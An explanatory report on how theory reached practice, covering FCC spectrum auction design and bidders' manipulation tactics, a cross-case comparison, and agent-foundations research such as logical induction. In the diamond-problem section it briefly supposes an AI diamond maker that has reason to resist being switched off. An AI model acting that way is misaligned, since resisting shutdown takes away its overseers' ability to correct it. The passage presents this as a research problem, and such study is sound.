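Milgrom devised the activity rule because an auction that keeps every licence open can drag on. A company that wants 100 licences might bid on one at a time and conceal its plans. Under the rule, a company's deposit sets its initial eligibility. Suppose its deposit covers ten licences. In the second round, it holds the high bid on four and makes new bids on three others, so its activity is seven. In the simplest version of the rule, it can be active on at most seven licences from the third round on. The FCC's version initially requires a company to be active on only a certain percentage of its eligibility, and raises that percentage in stages.

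When licences differ in size, the FCC measures the quantity of spectrum instead of counting licences. One common measure multiplies the bandwidth by the population the licence covers.

The design works well for substitutes, licences that can replace one another. Suppose two identical licences cover San Francisco, and three companies, each allowed only one, value a licence at 100, 80 and 60. Whenever one licence becomes more expensive than the other, a company that has been outbid can bid on the cheaper one. Both prices rise to about 60, the third company drops out, and the two companies that value the licences most win them. The companies don't have to guess which licence to bid on, as bidders in New Zealand did.

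Milgrom proved the general theorem in 2000, six years after the first sale, and Bulow, Levin and Milgrom state it in *Winning Play in Spectrum Auctions* (2009). Prices stop near the level at which demand equals supply if the licences are substitutes for every bidder and all bidders are "straightforward", meaning that in each round they choose the licences that would give them the most profit at current prices. Real bidders often violate both conditions.

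### The exposure problem

Some licences are complements, worth more together than separately. Suppose a company needs two licences for its network. The pair is worth 100 to it, but either alone is worth only 20. One rival will bid up to 45 for the first licence, and another will bid up to 70 for the second, but the company doesn't know this in advance.

The company bids on both licences and holds the first at 45 when the rival for that licence stops bidding. The price of the second keeps rising. The company stops at 55, because the pair would then cost 100, its full value to the company. It is left with one licence that cost 45 but is worth only 20 on its own, and this loss of 25 is an example of the exposure problem.

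Once the company is committed to the first licence, the second adds 80 to its value, so the company should be willing to pay up to 80 for it, which limits the loss better than stopping at 55.

| The company's plan | What it wins | Cost | Value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay no more than 20 for either licence | Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stop when the pair would cost 100 | First licence | 45 | 20 | −25 |
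| Pay up to 80 for the second licence | Both | 115 | 100 | −15 |

The cautious plan in the first row does best here, but it would miss a profit against weaker rivals. If they had stopped at 30 and 40, the company could have bought the pair for 70 and made a profit of 30. The outcomes in the last two rows are also inefficient, because the rivals value the licences at 45 and 70, or 115 in total.

The withdrawal rule helps a little. If the company gives up the first licence and someone then buys it for 40, the company pays 5 instead of losing 25. But Bulow and colleagues warn that the losing rival may have spent its money elsewhere by then.

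A more direct remedy is package bidding, which would let the company offer up to 100 for the pair, all or nothing. Its rivals' separate bids would beat that offer, and the company would lose without paying anything. Mark Bykowsky, an economist at another government agency, proposed a package auction for the first large sale of mobile phone licences. Milgrom recalls that nearly everyone thought too many details were unresolved to adopt it in the time available. Package auctions can also be complex, because ten licences can form 1,023 packages. And small bidders who could jointly beat a package bid may each wait for the others to raise their bids.

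Vickrey's theory extends to packages of licences, and under its assumptions truthful bidding is still best. Each winner pays the amount by which its presence reduces the value the other bidders receive. Bulow and colleagues give an example of how badly this can go wrong. One bidder offers 10 for licences A and B together, and two others offer 9 each, one for A and one for B. The single bids win because they total 18. Without the bidder for A, the other bidders would receive a value of 10, and with it they receive 9, so the bidder for A pays 1, as does the bidder for B. If each licence is really worth only 2 to its winner, the two have cheated the seller and the package bidder by agreeing to exaggerate.

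### From the first sale to bidders' countermoves

The FCC held its first auction in July 1994, within the deadline. The agency sold ten nationwide licences for narrowband services, such as advanced paging, in five days for $617 million, according to *Money Out of Thin Air*. This was 33 years after Vickrey's paper, or 29 if New Zealand's sales count as the first regular use. Milgrom reports that auctions based on theorists' designs had raised more than $100 billion worldwide by the end of 2001.

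An auction is efficient if the licences go to the companies that value them most. Revenue doesn't show whether this happened, and only the companies know how much they valued the licences. Milgrom provides some indirect evidence, noting that close substitutes usually sold for similar prices, unlike in most older auctions. In laboratory auctions, experimenters assign the values, so they can measure efficiency exactly. Banks and colleagues found that several of the FCC's rules reduced efficiency, and that the designers faced a tradeoff between efficiency and speed. When licences were complements, a package auction designed for the FCC by the consulting firm Charles River Associates was more efficient but took much longer.

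Jeremy Fox and Patrick Bajari later estimated bidders' values from an FCC sale in 1995 and 1996. They concluded that a few large regional licences would have created more value than the hundreds of small ones on offer. If they are right, the licence boundaries, which companies could not correct by bidding, did more harm than the bidding rules.

Bidders soon found ways to communicate through their bids. In a later sale, the telephone company US West was competing with a smaller company, McLeod, for licence number 378, which covered Rochester, Minnesota. US West bid $313,378 for a licence in Waterloo, Iowa, that McLeod had been winning, using the last three digits to show McLeod that it was being punished for competing for Rochester. Cramton reports that the FCC ended this practice by restricting bids to whole multiples of the minimum step.

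Banks and colleagues blame part of the trouble on the theory of linked values. The designers thought that bidders would learn more from one another if they knew who was bidding, so the FCC revealed their names. Revealing the names also made it easier for bidders to collude. The FCC then added rules against collusion, which created new opportunities for manipulation and led to still more rules.

A large bidder can also gain without communicating. Suppose one company wants two identical licences, worth 100 each to it, and a rival wants one, worth 80. If the large company bids for both, it pushes the price of each to 80 and makes a profit of 40. If it settles for one while the price is near zero, it makes nearly 100. The rival then wins a licence that the large company values more highly. Economists call this strategy demand reduction, and it violates the theorem's assumption of straightforward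 bidding.

The worst failures came from payment terms. To help small businesses, the FCC let them pay for some licences in instalments. Suppose a licence is equally likely to turn out to be worth 150 or 50, and a bidder pays only 10 percent up front. If it is worth 50, the bidder can default and lose only the deposit. The bidder can therefore bid as much as 136 for a licence worth 100 on average and still expect to break even. NextWave, the largest such buyer, bid about $4.7 billion in 1996 and filed for bankruptcy two years later. The litigation over its licences reached the Supreme Court, which ruled against the FCC in 2003. Cramton concludes that instalment payments caused speculative bidding, bankruptcy and long delays in using the spectrum.

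### The 2006 sale

Bulow and colleagues describe a sale in which bidders needed theory as much as the designers did. In 2006 the FCC offered 1,122 licences to 168 bidders and raised $13.9 billion. SpectrumCo, a group of cable television companies, bought licences covering 91 percent of the population for less than $2.4 billion. Those licences would have cost more than $3.5 billion at the prices the big phone companies paid in the same auction.

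The theory of substitutes predicts that such a price gap should close as bidders switch to cheaper licences. The activity rule, which kept the auction moving, was one reason bidders didn't switch. A company that moved from a licence for 30 megahertz (MHz) to one for 10 MHz in the same area used only a third as much eligibility, so it might be unable to move back. It could bid on three 10 MHz licences instead, but it might win only two of them.

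SpectrumCo faced a severe exposure problem because it wanted a nationwide network. Its advisers, who included all three economists, found a way to forecast final prices by adding up all the bids in each round, including losing ones. This total tends to level off when bidders reach the limits of their budgets. If the high bids come to $10 billion but all bids together have levelled off at $15 billion, the sale will probably end near $15 billion. A bidder can therefore estimate early whether it can afford a complete network.

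SpectrumCo's advisers also planned to influence the auction's pace so that large licences would reach their final prices before small ones. A competing group of satellite television companies quit early without buying anything and complained to the FCC that the rules disadvantaged new entrants. Bulow and colleagues acknowledge that luck contributed to the result, and as paid advisers they had a reason to emphasize strategy, but the price gap is documented. Milgrom had helped to write the auction rules before he advised a bidder on how to use them.

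### How much of the design came from theory

The auctions' designers describe them as a triumph for game theory, the mathematics of strategic behaviour. Milgrom recalls that in 1993 economists still disagreed about whether game theory had any practical relevance, and that by 2000 the US National Science Foundation was citing the auctions to justify funding basic research. He and Wilson won the 2020 Nobel Prize in economics for their work on auctions.

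Edward Nik-Khah, a historian of economics, disputes this account in *A Tale of Two Auctions* (2008) and related work. He argues that the theorists were mostly working for future bidders and that their proposals served those clients. Milgrom and Wilson advised Pacific Bell, and McAfee advised AirTouch, another telephone company. In Nik-Khah's view, game theory could not identify the best design, experimental economists did much to make one usable, and the government's wider aims suffered.

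No theorem in 1994 determined the size of the bidding steps, the percentages in the activity rule or how the auction would perform when licences were complements. Theorists also disagreed about when to close the bidding. McAfee wanted to close each licence separately once bidding on it had stopped, while Milgrom and Wilson wanted to keep all of them open. Charles Plott and other experimenters at the California Institute of Technology ran trial auctions with paid subjects and checked the FCC's software before it handled real money. The FCC's chairman, Reed Hundt, asked his staff whether the plan could work in the time available, and they told him it could.

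Companies also negotiated over what the FCC would sell. MCI, a long-distance telephone company, lobbied for a single nationwide licence. Limits on how much spectrum a company could hold in one area would have kept existing mobile operators from bidding for the nationwide licence, so MCI might have bought it cheaply. The FCC chose regional licences instead.

But a client's interest in a rule doesn't make the rule bad. The companies' interests often conflicted, and Kwerel, who worked for none of the bidders, could choose among their proposals. Theory gave him a reason to sell substitutes together in open rounds, and New Zealand had shown what could happen otherwise. Bidders' interests in 1994 also don't explain why governments on several continents adopted the same format for different companies, though inertia may explain some of that. Cramton counts 72 such auctions at the FCC by 2009 and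 notes how quickly the agency stopped making major changes.

Several of the experimenters who criticised the FCC's format had designed package auctions themselves, so they had interests too. The most defensible conclusion is that theory supplied the auction's general form, the activity rule and a way to diagnose failures, while experiments and negotiation supplied much of what made it workable. Nik-Khah is right that the designers' account gives theory too much credit. Milgrom himself wrote that theory needs to be supplemented with experiments and practical judgement.

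### Buying back television channels

The FCC's most ambitious auction took place in 2016 and 2017. Phone companies wanted frequencies that television stations were using, so in 2012 Congress authorized an incentive auction. The FCC would pay some stations to give up their frequencies, move the others into fewer channels, and sell the cleared spectrum.

Two stations close together cannot use the same channel without interfering. If three stations all interfere with one another and only two channels remain, the FCC has to buy out one of them. The FCC's actual problem involved nearly 3,000 American and Canadian stations and more than two million restrictions on which pairs could use which channels. Deciding whether a given set of stations fits is a version of graph colouring, and no known method solves every large case quickly.

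This ruled out the standard Vickrey auction, which requires an exact solution for the best set of stations to buy, and another exact solution to calculate each winner's payment. Each payment is the difference between two large totals, so a 1 percent error in one total of $10 billion would change the payment by $100 million, more than most stations were worth.

The designers, led by Milgrom, used falling prices instead. The FCC offered each station a high price to go off the air and lowered the offer round by round. A station that found the offer too low left the auction and kept broadcasting. Before the FCC lowered a station's offer, a computer checked whether that station could still fit on the air alongside all those that had already left the auction. If it couldn't, the FCC bought it at the current price.

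Suppose the three interfering stations are worth 30, 50 and 80 to their owners, and offers start at 100. The third station leaves the auction when the offer falls to 80, and the second leaves at 50. The first station then no longer fits, so its offer freezes at 50. Its owner gets 50 for a station worth 30, and could not have raised that price by leaving early or staying longer. This is Vickrey's rule in reverse, but the computer has to answer only a yes-or-no question at each step.

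Even those questions were hard, and the auction required a great many of them. *Deep Optimization for Spectrum Repacking* (Neil Newman, Alexandre Fréchette and Kevin Leyton-Brown, 2018) describes SATFC, the program used to answer them. SATFC turned each question into a satisfiability problem, which means deciding whether some combination of true and false values meets a list of logical conditions. A typical condition is that two particular stations are not both on channel 30. The team used automated search to choose eight complementary algorithms that ran in parallel, and tuned them on simulated auctions. In the team's own simulations, SATFC answered more than 95 percent of the questions in the short time allowed.

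Unlike the fast optimization used in rocket landing, the SATFC solver was not guaranteed to finish within a set time, so the designers made its failures safe. If it ran out of time, the auction treated the answer as no and stopped lowering the offer to that station. The FCC might then pay too much for the station, but it would never promise channels that didn't exist.

The FCC started with an ambitious target and reduced it until phone companies' bids covered the cost:

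| Stage | Spectrum to clear | Stations' price | Phone companies' bids |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 126 MHz | $86.4 billion | $23.1 billion |
| 2 | 114 MHz | $54.6 billion | $21.5 billion |
| 3 | 108 MHz | $40.3 billion | $19.7 billion |
| 4 | 84 MHz | $10.05 billion | $19.8 billion |

175 stations shared the $10.05 billion, and more than $7 billion went to reduce the federal deficit. Nearly a thousand other stations had to change channels, and most had done so by mid-2020.

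The incentive to bid truthfully holds only for an owner with one station. Suppose one company owns the stations worth 30 and 50. After the third station leaves at 80, the company can withdraw the second at 79. The first then no longer fits, so its offer freezes at 79 instead of 50. Private equity firms had bought dozens of stations before the auction, and Ulrich Doraszelski and colleagues estimated that owners of several stations could raise payments substantially in this way.

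### American auctions up to late 2026

Congress let the FCC's authority to hold auctions lapse in 2023. It then allowed one exception, a sale of 200 mobile licences left over from 2014 (Neenan, *AWS-3 Auction Concludes With Bids Totalling $3.5 billion*, 2026). Earlier bidders had defaulted on these licences or withdrawn their bids (FCC, 2026). Most came from two companies, largely owned by DISH Network, that gave up some of the licences they had won after the FCC refused them about $3.3 billion in small-business discounts.

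The new sale ran for 72 rounds in June 2026 and attracted 17 bidders. The FCC's *Auction of Advanced Wireless Services (AWS-3) Licenses Closes* (2026) lists seven winners and total bids of $3.57 billion. Verizon bid more than $3 billion of that, while T-Mobile won the most licences (102), according to Telecompetitor's *FCC announces winners of its recent spectrum auction*. The FCC could not calculate the final penalties for some of the bids withdrawn in 2014 until after this sale, because those penalties depend on the price at which the licence is later sold.

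Default is also much more expensive than it was for the instalment buyers of the 1990s. Under the 2026 rules, if a winner defaults on a bid of 100 and the licence later sells for 70, it owes the shortfall of 30 plus 20 percent of the lower price, or 44 in all.

The June sale used an ascending clock, in which the FCC sets the price of each licence in each round and companies say whether they still want it at that price. Since bidders can't freely choose the amounts they bid, they have less opportunity to send messages like US West's.

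Congress has since restored the FCC's authority and told it to make 800 MHz available by 2034. The FCC's *Upper C-band (3.98-4.2 GHz)* (2026) sets aside 160 MHz for the next large sale, although Congress required only 100 MHz by July 4, 2027. Neenan's *FCC Sets Upper C-band Auction Schedule* (2026) reports that bidding will start on April 27. The FCC proposed a clock auction for interchangeable blocks, so that companies no longer have to guess which of several identical licences to pursue, followed by a separate round of bidding for specific frequencies. The FCC still uses the 1994 format, the simultaneous multiple-round auction, for radio stations. Lerman Senter's *FCC Sets Procedures, Dates, and Minimum Bids for Full Power FM Auction* describes a sale of 132 FM permits in this format in February 2027, in which the FCC will limit disclosure of bidders' names until the auction closes.

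## What the successful cases share and where they differ

Every theory in these cases ran into trouble when people first used it. Optimal control has three rows in the table because its uses in flight paths, chemical plants and rocket landings had such different histories.

| Case | Who posed the problem | What the theory gave | Lag in years | What broke on first use | Who repaired it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
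| Sequential test | US Navy | A procedure | 2 to 12 | Some tests could run too long | Users, who capped the length, and later theorists |
| Kalman filter | Kalman, then NASA | A procedure | 5 to 9 | The theorem didn't cover nonlinear flight; rounding errors | Engineers at NASA and MIT |
| Information theory | Shannon | A limit | 15 to 20 | Nobody could decode the codes in the proof | Coding theorists and a circuit designer |
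| Flight paths | Missile and aircraft makers | Equations for the best plan | Under 10 | The equations were too hard to solve | Engineers who knew the theory |
| Model predictive control | Refinery engineers | The idea of constant replanning | 10 to 20 | Early controllers ignored limits on valves and temperatures | Refinery engineers; theorists later proved stability |
| Rocket landing | Researchers planning Mars landings | A proof that a fast calculation finds the best path | At most 9 | The proof left out air resistance | Engineers at SpaceX |
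| LQG and robust control | Theorists, then the Navy and NASA | A procedure, then a test for model error | 20 or more for LQG, about 11 for robust control | Small model errors made optimal designs unstable | Theorists working with industry |
| Auction theory | Economists, then Congress | A general format | 29 to 33 | Embarrassing prices, coded bids, defaults | Theorists, experimenters and officials |

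Much of the difference in lag came from how long it took for a customer or a usable method to appear. For auction theory, three decades passed before governments wanted to sell spectrum. Theories that began with a customer's problem generally reached use sooner than those that began with a problem theorists chose themselves, though eight cases are too few to be sure.

### Theorists with a use in mind

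Work on practical problems can produce deep theory. Louis Pasteur helped to found microbiology while working on spoiled wine and sick silkworms. Stokes, in *Completing the Bush Model*, asks separately whether researchers seek fundamental understanding and whether they have a use in mind. Pasteur sought both, while the physicist Niels Bohr sought only understanding and Thomas Edison sought only use. Stokes's two questions replace the single line from science to technology that Vannevar Bush, who had directed US wartime research, described in 1945. Bush wrote that scientists do basic research without thought of practical ends, and that new technology follows from it. His account reflects an influential American view that practical problems are a poor starting point for deep theory.

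Most of the cases resemble Pasteur's work, which sought both basic understanding and practical use. Wald developed a general theory to answer the Navy's question, and Shannon studied the limits of communication at a telephone company's laboratory. Stokes also points out that scientific problems often come from technology. Irving Langmuir won a Nobel Prize for explaining the surfaces of General Electric's electronic components, which no scientist had seen until industry made them. Theorists similarly had to explain turbo codes after engineers had built them. Refinery controllers had been running for 20 years before theorists published a stable version that respected the plant's limits.

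But a practical motive doesn't predict practical success. The theorists behind LQG also had uses in mind, but their method disappointed its first users. Wald and Shannon had a similar mix of motives, yet Wald's theory took as little as two years to reach regular use and Shannon's took at least 15.

Walter Vincenti, an aeronautical engineer who became a historian, says in the interview *What Engineers Know* (Invention & Technology, 1997) that one has to "look hard" for technologies in which the theory came before the practice. Thermodynamics, for example, began as an attempt to explain steam engines that were already running. Turbo codes fit his account, but Wald's test, the Kalman filter and information theory do not. If he is right, these three are exceptions, and anyone who judges from such cases will overestimate how often theory comes first.

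Vincenti also describes a railway bridge that British engineers built in Wales in the 1840s from huge iron tubes that the trains ran through. Few people copied it, because it used too much material and was hard to ventilate. But its designers had learned how thin metal walls buckle, and that knowledge later helped people design cranes, ships and aircraft. LQG was similarly useful to control theory, because the study of its failures led to robust control.

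### A performance measure that users accept

Six conditions might explain why these theories reached engineering. One is that the theory improves something its users already want to improve. The Navy wanted to fire fewer rounds, navigators wanted smaller position errors, and refineries wanted more profit. In space communication, each decibel of improvement had a price. LQG's performance measure, by contrast, left out the stability margins that its users required.

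Spectrum auctions came closest to succeeding without an agreed measure. Economists wanted efficiency, which nobody can observe directly, while the public could see the prices. Roth cites John McMillan, an economist who advised the FCC, to explain that a second-price auction seemed politically unwise because critics could say the government was selling licences for less than it knew companies would pay. The American sales went ahead because Congress had ordered them, and the high revenue probably mattered more to their reputation than any evidence of efficiency.

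### A model whose quantities can be measured

Engineers could measure most of what the successful models required. Tests showed that deep-space noise matched Shannon's assumptions, and Shell's engineers moved a valve to see how the furnace responded. The data on the F-8C fighter, by contrast, were contradictory.

Auctions are again the exception. No regulator can measure what a licence is worth to each company, but the ascending format works anyway because companies reveal some of this information through their bids. PID controllers, the most widely used of all, don't need a model. The condition should therefore be weakened to require only that engineers can measure the quantities in the model or use a method that doesn't need those measurements.

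The model also doesn't have to fit exactly. When Roth began redesigning the American doctors' clearinghouse in 1995, none of the theorems in his book on matching applied directly. The theory is about stable matchings, in which no doctor and hospital would both prefer each other to their assigned partners. Gale and Shapley proved that a stable matching always exists in a simple market where each doctor wants one job. But about 4 percent of the applicants were in couples who needed two jobs, usually in the same city, and with couples a stable matching may not exist.

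Roth needed to know how often this would happen, but no theorem could tell him. Computer experiments showed that it was rare in large markets, so the simple theory was a good guide. Simulations similarly supported the use of the extended Kalman filter, to which the original theorem also no longer applied. But Roth calls his result "unanticipated good luck", and Doyle's LQG example shows that even a very small model error can make a design fail.

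### A procedure that available computers can run

Each of these procedures came into regular use only once its users could carry out the calculation. A clerk could draw up Wald's table by hand, and the Kalman filter suited the small computers on spacecraft. The study of optimal flight paths made little progress until engineers had digital computers and an efficient algorithm.

Information theory succeeded for decades before it met this condition, because its first contribution was a limit that engineers used to judge their designs long before any code came close to it. The condition therefore applies to theories that offer procedures, and a theory that offers a limit can be useful without meeting it.

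A problem that is intractable in the worst case may still be manageable in practice. Roth gives the example of package auctions, where the auctioneer has to find the combination of bids that brings in the most money. No known method does this quickly in every case, but commercial software usually can if most bidders bid on only a few packages. Partly for this reason, the FCC limited each bidder to a dozen packages in its rules for a planned package auction.

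### A customer with an urgent need and the authority to adopt

Regular use requires a user, so part of this condition is true by definition. The parts worth testing are the urgency and the authority.

Urgency often helped, but it wasn't necessary. The Navy was at war, NASA had a date for the Moon landing, and the FCC had a legal deadline. The doctors' clearinghouse was in a crisis of confidence when it hired Roth, and it adopted his design within two years. But refineries had no deadline and took up model predictive control for the extra profit.

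Authority mattered in every case. Shell's engineers could put a controller into their company's plants, and the FCC could impose its auction rules on a whole industry. But a customer with urgency and authority is not enough. The Navy and NASA had real control problems and the money to work on them, but LQG still gave poor results in the submarine study.

### People who know both the theory and the application

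People who worked with both the theory and its applications made most of the repairs in the table, because they could tell which assumptions were safe to break. Stanley Schmidt brought the Kalman filter into NASA, Lars Blackmore took his landing research to SpaceX, and Paul Milgrom worked both on auction theory and with companies that bid in auctions.

Shell's refinery engineers and Claude Berrou, the circuit designer behind turbo codes, produced working designs without much of the theory and before theorists could fully explain them. An industry can therefore succeed without people who know both the theory and the engineering, but the theory then deserves less credit for what the industry builds.

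### Trials whose failures are survivable and informative

Every case involved some kind of trial. The LQG-controlled submarine surfaced only in a simulation, and the landing algorithm flew on a small test rocket before anyone relied on it.

In *The Experimental Assessment of Engineering Theory as a Tool for Design*, Vincenti (2001) describes how much a failed trial can teach. In the 1940s he ran a supersonic wind tunnel at what is now NASA Ames. A new theory predicted that a triangular wing would have much less drag if its thickest part were farther forward. His group tested two wings and found that the one that was thickest 20 percent of the way back had more drag than the one that was thickest at 50 percent.

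The theory treated air as frictionless, so the group suspected friction. They coated both wings with a liquid that dries faster under turbulent air, ran the tunnel, and dusted the wings with talcum powder, which stuck only where the surface was still wet. Smooth flow, which causes much less friction than turbulent flow, covered about three quarters of the second wing but only a quarter of the first. Moving the thickest part forward had reduced the drag from air pressure, as predicted, but the same change in pressure had made the air turbulent and increased the friction.

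The LQG failures were similar. Each time, designers improved the quantity in the model at the expense of something the model left out. Optimal designs are especially prone to this because optimization makes any change that improves the score, including changes whose benefit exists only in the model.

Auctions are the hardest of these systems to test, because companies search much more thoroughly for loopholes when billions of dollars are at stake. The FCC learned partly from other countries' failures. Roth describes an Australian sale of satellite television licences in which the next-highest bid won if the winner withdrew. A newcomer submitted the highest bid, the second highest and several lower ones, then withdrew them one after another and ended up with two licences at a fraction of its original price. The FCC had this sale in mind when it wrote its rules on deposits and withdrawn bids.

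### Comparing parts of the same theory

Wald's test and Vickrey's auction differ in so many ways that it is hard to say why people adopted one sooner. A within-case comparison compares a part of a theory that people adopted with a part of the same theory that they did not. The two parts usually share the same decade, customers and experts, which leaves fewer possible explanations for the difference.

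| Adopted | Passed over | Advantage of the version passed over | Advantage of the adopted version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extended Kalman filter | Exact nonlinear filter | Optimal even for nonlinear systems | A small computer could run it |
| Codes with practical decoders | Random codes | Proof that they reach channel capacity | A receiver could decode them |
| Robust control | LQG in its original form | Lowest possible cost if the model is right | It allowed for stated model errors |
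| Simultaneous ascending auction | Second-price and package auctions | Truthful bidding, or no exposure problem | It was simpler and easier to defend in public |

The filtering comparison is the cleanest because engineers knew about both methods and had the same uses for them, so the main difference was the amount of computing each required. The comparison of codes also suggests that computability affects whether a method gets used. Slow computers explain only part of the long neglect of Gallager's codes, though, since a procedure that computers can run may still go unused if nobody looks at it.

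The comparison of robust control with LQG is weaker evidence, because engineers kept using LQG in modified forms. *Multivariable Control System Design for a Submarine* (Lively, 1983) designs a controller for a full-size submarine using one of these forms, LQG/LTR, which adjusts the design to recover its stability margins. Most of industry has not embraced robust control either. When IFAC (2018), the control engineers' federation, surveyed its industry committee, 35 percent of respondents thought robust control had had little or no impact, compared with 11 percent for model predictive control. Still, after the LQG failures, theorists added model error to the problem, which suggests that the original performance measure was at fault.

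The auction comparison involves several conditions. Second-price sales had an image problem, and package auctions were slow. Roth adds that bidders in a package auction might "park" bids on packages unlikely to win, to stay active while hiding their plans.

In all four comparisons, users passed over the version with the more attractive theorem. Wald's test is the exception, because inspectors could use the optimal rule almost unchanged. The comparisons best support the idea that a theory needs to be computable, followed by the idea that its performance measure needs to cover what users care about. They can't show whether a theory needs a powerful customer or people who know both the theory and its application, because the two versions in each pair generally had the same customers and experts.

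### Why a list of successes is not enough

A condition that every success meets may be just as common among failures. Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, gives an example from political science. Scholars who wanted to explain rapid economic growth often studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico. All five governments kept tight control over workers, and many of these scholars concluded that this control helped growth.

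Geddes tested the idea by scoring countries on a four-point scale of labour repression. In a group of East Asian countries, the score accounted for 56 percent of the variation in growth. In a much larger sample from across the developing world, it accounted for 7 percent, and the more repressive countries grew slightly more slowly on average. Slow-growing countries repressed labour just as often as fast-growing ones.

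The six conditions could mislead in the same way. Suppose 90 of every 100 theories have someone who knows both the mathematics and the application, and that this has no effect on whether a theory reaches engineering. If ten of the 100 reach engineering, about nine of those ten will still have such a person. According to Geddes, a sample of successes can explain only differences among those successes. The differences in lag and the within-case comparisons are therefore better supported than any claim about what all successful theories need.

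A list of successes also can't show how often theories succeed. To estimate a success rate in medicine, *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications* (2003) followed 101 articles that had appeared in six major journals between 1979 and 1983 and clearly promised a new treatment or means of prevention. *How often do highly promising cancer biology discoveries translate into effective treatments?* (Waters and Prasad, 2021) reports that 19 of the 101 led to a randomized trial with a positive result. By 2003, only five had led to a licensed treatment and only one to a treatment in extensive use, according to a passage quoted in Science-Based Medicine's *The life cycle of translational research*.

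Roth's smaller sample, which includes failures, lists 16 clearinghouses that matched people to jobs or other positions, mostly in medicine. Nine produced stable matchings, and all nine were still in use when he wrote, although lawyers in one Canadian province had stopped using one of them. Five of the seven that did not produce stable matchings had failed.

Newcastle's scheme for matching doctors with hospitals was one of the failures. It multiplied the rank a hospital gave a doctor by the rank the doctor gave the hospital, and matched the pairs with the lowest products first. If a hospital and a doctor ranked each other fourth, their product was 16. The hospital could instead be matched with its fifteenth choice if that doctor had ranked it first, because their product was 15. The hospital and the doctor it ranked fourth could then both have a reason to make a private deal.

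The cities differed in other ways too, so Roth and John Kagel compared the algorithms in a laboratory. Their subjects played employers and workers, and lost up to $2 if they agreed on a match early instead of waiting for the clearinghouse. Early deals became less common over time with the stable algorithm that Edinburgh had used successfully, but not with Newcastle's. The two unstable clearinghouses that survived were in the smallest markets, each serving a single medical school. In a later experiment with otherwise identical markets, their type of algorithm worked no better than Newcastle's.

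A fair sample of formal theories would take more work. Researchers could draw papers at random from all those in journals of the 1950s to the 1970s that proposed a theory of decision, estimation or control and claimed a practical use for it. They would have to follow each theory for about 40 years, since a shorter study could have counted auction theory as a failure. They would also need to decide in advance what counts as use, and to look for limits and concepts as well as procedures, even though limits and concepts leave fewer traces. They should score the six conditions only from documents written before the outcome was known, because someone who already knows that a theory succeeded can easily find an eager customer in its past.

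## What agent foundations has produced and which precedents it cites

Nobody knows yet whether agent foundations will reach engineering. One of the clearest statements of its aims is a 2015 post by Nate Soares for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that then had a three-person research team. The team looked for problems that nobody could solve even if the task were much simpler, for instance with unlimited computing power and a very simple goal.

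### The diamond problem

Soares's example is a computer the size of Jupiter, connected to robotic factories, that has to make as much diamond as possible. With that much computing power, programmers could already solve some tasks by brute force. One such task would be to score well with an indestructible box that shows pictures, asks questions about them and scores the answers. Without needing to know what is in the pictures, a program could treat every short program as a theory of the box, discard those that conflict with what it has seen, and give the answers that the remaining theories predict will score highest.

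Diamond doesn't come with a score. The computer would have to look inside its own description of the world and find the carbon atoms, and in 2015 nobody knew how to write a program that could do this, however slowly. The example leads to most of the problems that the field studies:

- **Logical facts.** A computer may have a program's full code but not enough time to work out what the program will do.
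- **Embedded agents.** Standard theories put the agent outside its environment. *Embedded Agency* (2019) surveys what goes wrong when the agent is part of the world, so that its model has to fit inside the thing it describes and its own parts can be modified or work against one another.
- **Decision theory.** An agent chooses by comparing what would happen after each action. But if the agent is a fixed program, it will take only one of those actions, and it is logically impossible for it to take the others.
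- **Goals that survive a new model.** The computer might start with a model made of atoms and later discover protons and electrons. It would still have to recognize diamond.
- **Accepting correction.** A diamond maker that its programmers switch off makes less diamond, so it has a reason to resist them.

Soares wanted theory first because he thought testing would not be enough. In 2002 Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary search to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal. One of the circuits used the tracks on its board as a radio receiver and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. They would not have found the problem by testing their designs in a simulation that left out radio. Soares expected this kind of model error to be far more dangerous in a machine more intelligent than its designers.

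### Logical induction

Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow for uncertainty about mathematics. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. In formal logic, any true statement implies every mathematical truth, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies that the digit is 7. Under the laws of probability, a statement can't be less likely than one that implies it, so a perfectly consistent reasoner must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. A sensible person who hasn't calculated the digit would give 7 a probability of 10 percent.

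Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, proposed a standard for such reasoning. Each mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true, and the reasoner's probability is the price at which it will buy or sell. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits from it while risking a limited sum. ("Reasonably fast" means polynomial time, so the computing time grows only as a power of the number of days.)

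Suppose the reasoner prices a statement at 40 cents and its opposite at 45 cents. A trader can buy both for 85 cents and is sure to collect $1. If the reasoner kept making this mistake, the trader's profits would be unlimited, so a logical inductor must eventually stop making it. Similarly, if shares in "the *n*th digit of π is a 7" always cost 5 cents, a trader who kept buying them would get back about 10 cents per share on average. The price must therefore approach 10 cents, unless there is a fast way to predict the digits.

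Garrabrant and colleagues also gave an algorithm that meets the standard. Each day it combines a growing list of traders into one fund, then looks for prices that limit how much the fund can gain. The limit is 50 cents on the first day and halves each day after that, so the total stays below $1. The traders must adjust their orders smoothly as prices change. Otherwise a statement such as "today's price for this statement is below 50 cents" would have no stable price, because traders would buy it below 50 cents and sell it at 50 cents or more.

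The algorithm finds its prices by trying one list after another. For only 100 statements priced in whole cents, there are more than 10<sup>200</sup> possible lists. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge the method's "abysmal runtime". They also proved that, whatever the algorithm, nobody can calculate how long the prices of provable statements will take to become reliable. Anyone who could would also be able to determine whether any given statement has a proof, which Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 to be impossible in general.

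Logical induction is therefore stated as a procedure, but its main contribution is a concept: a definition of good reasoning with limited time, together with a proof that a computer program can satisfy it. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) calls it the "crown jewel" of research on logical uncertainty. Like Shannon's random codes, logical induction uses a method nobody can run to show that something is possible, but it gives no number like channel capacity for judging a practical reasoner. Garrabrant and colleagues suggested trying a less computationally demanding version, with a few simple traders in a narrow subject, and left open whether it would work.

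### Why a general agent must contain a world model

Some AI systems plan with an explicit model of their surroundings, while others only learn which action to take. Researchers have long disagreed about whether the second kind can become generally capable without a model. In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues proved that it cannot. They work at Google DeepMind rather than at an agent foundations group, but the field studies the same question.

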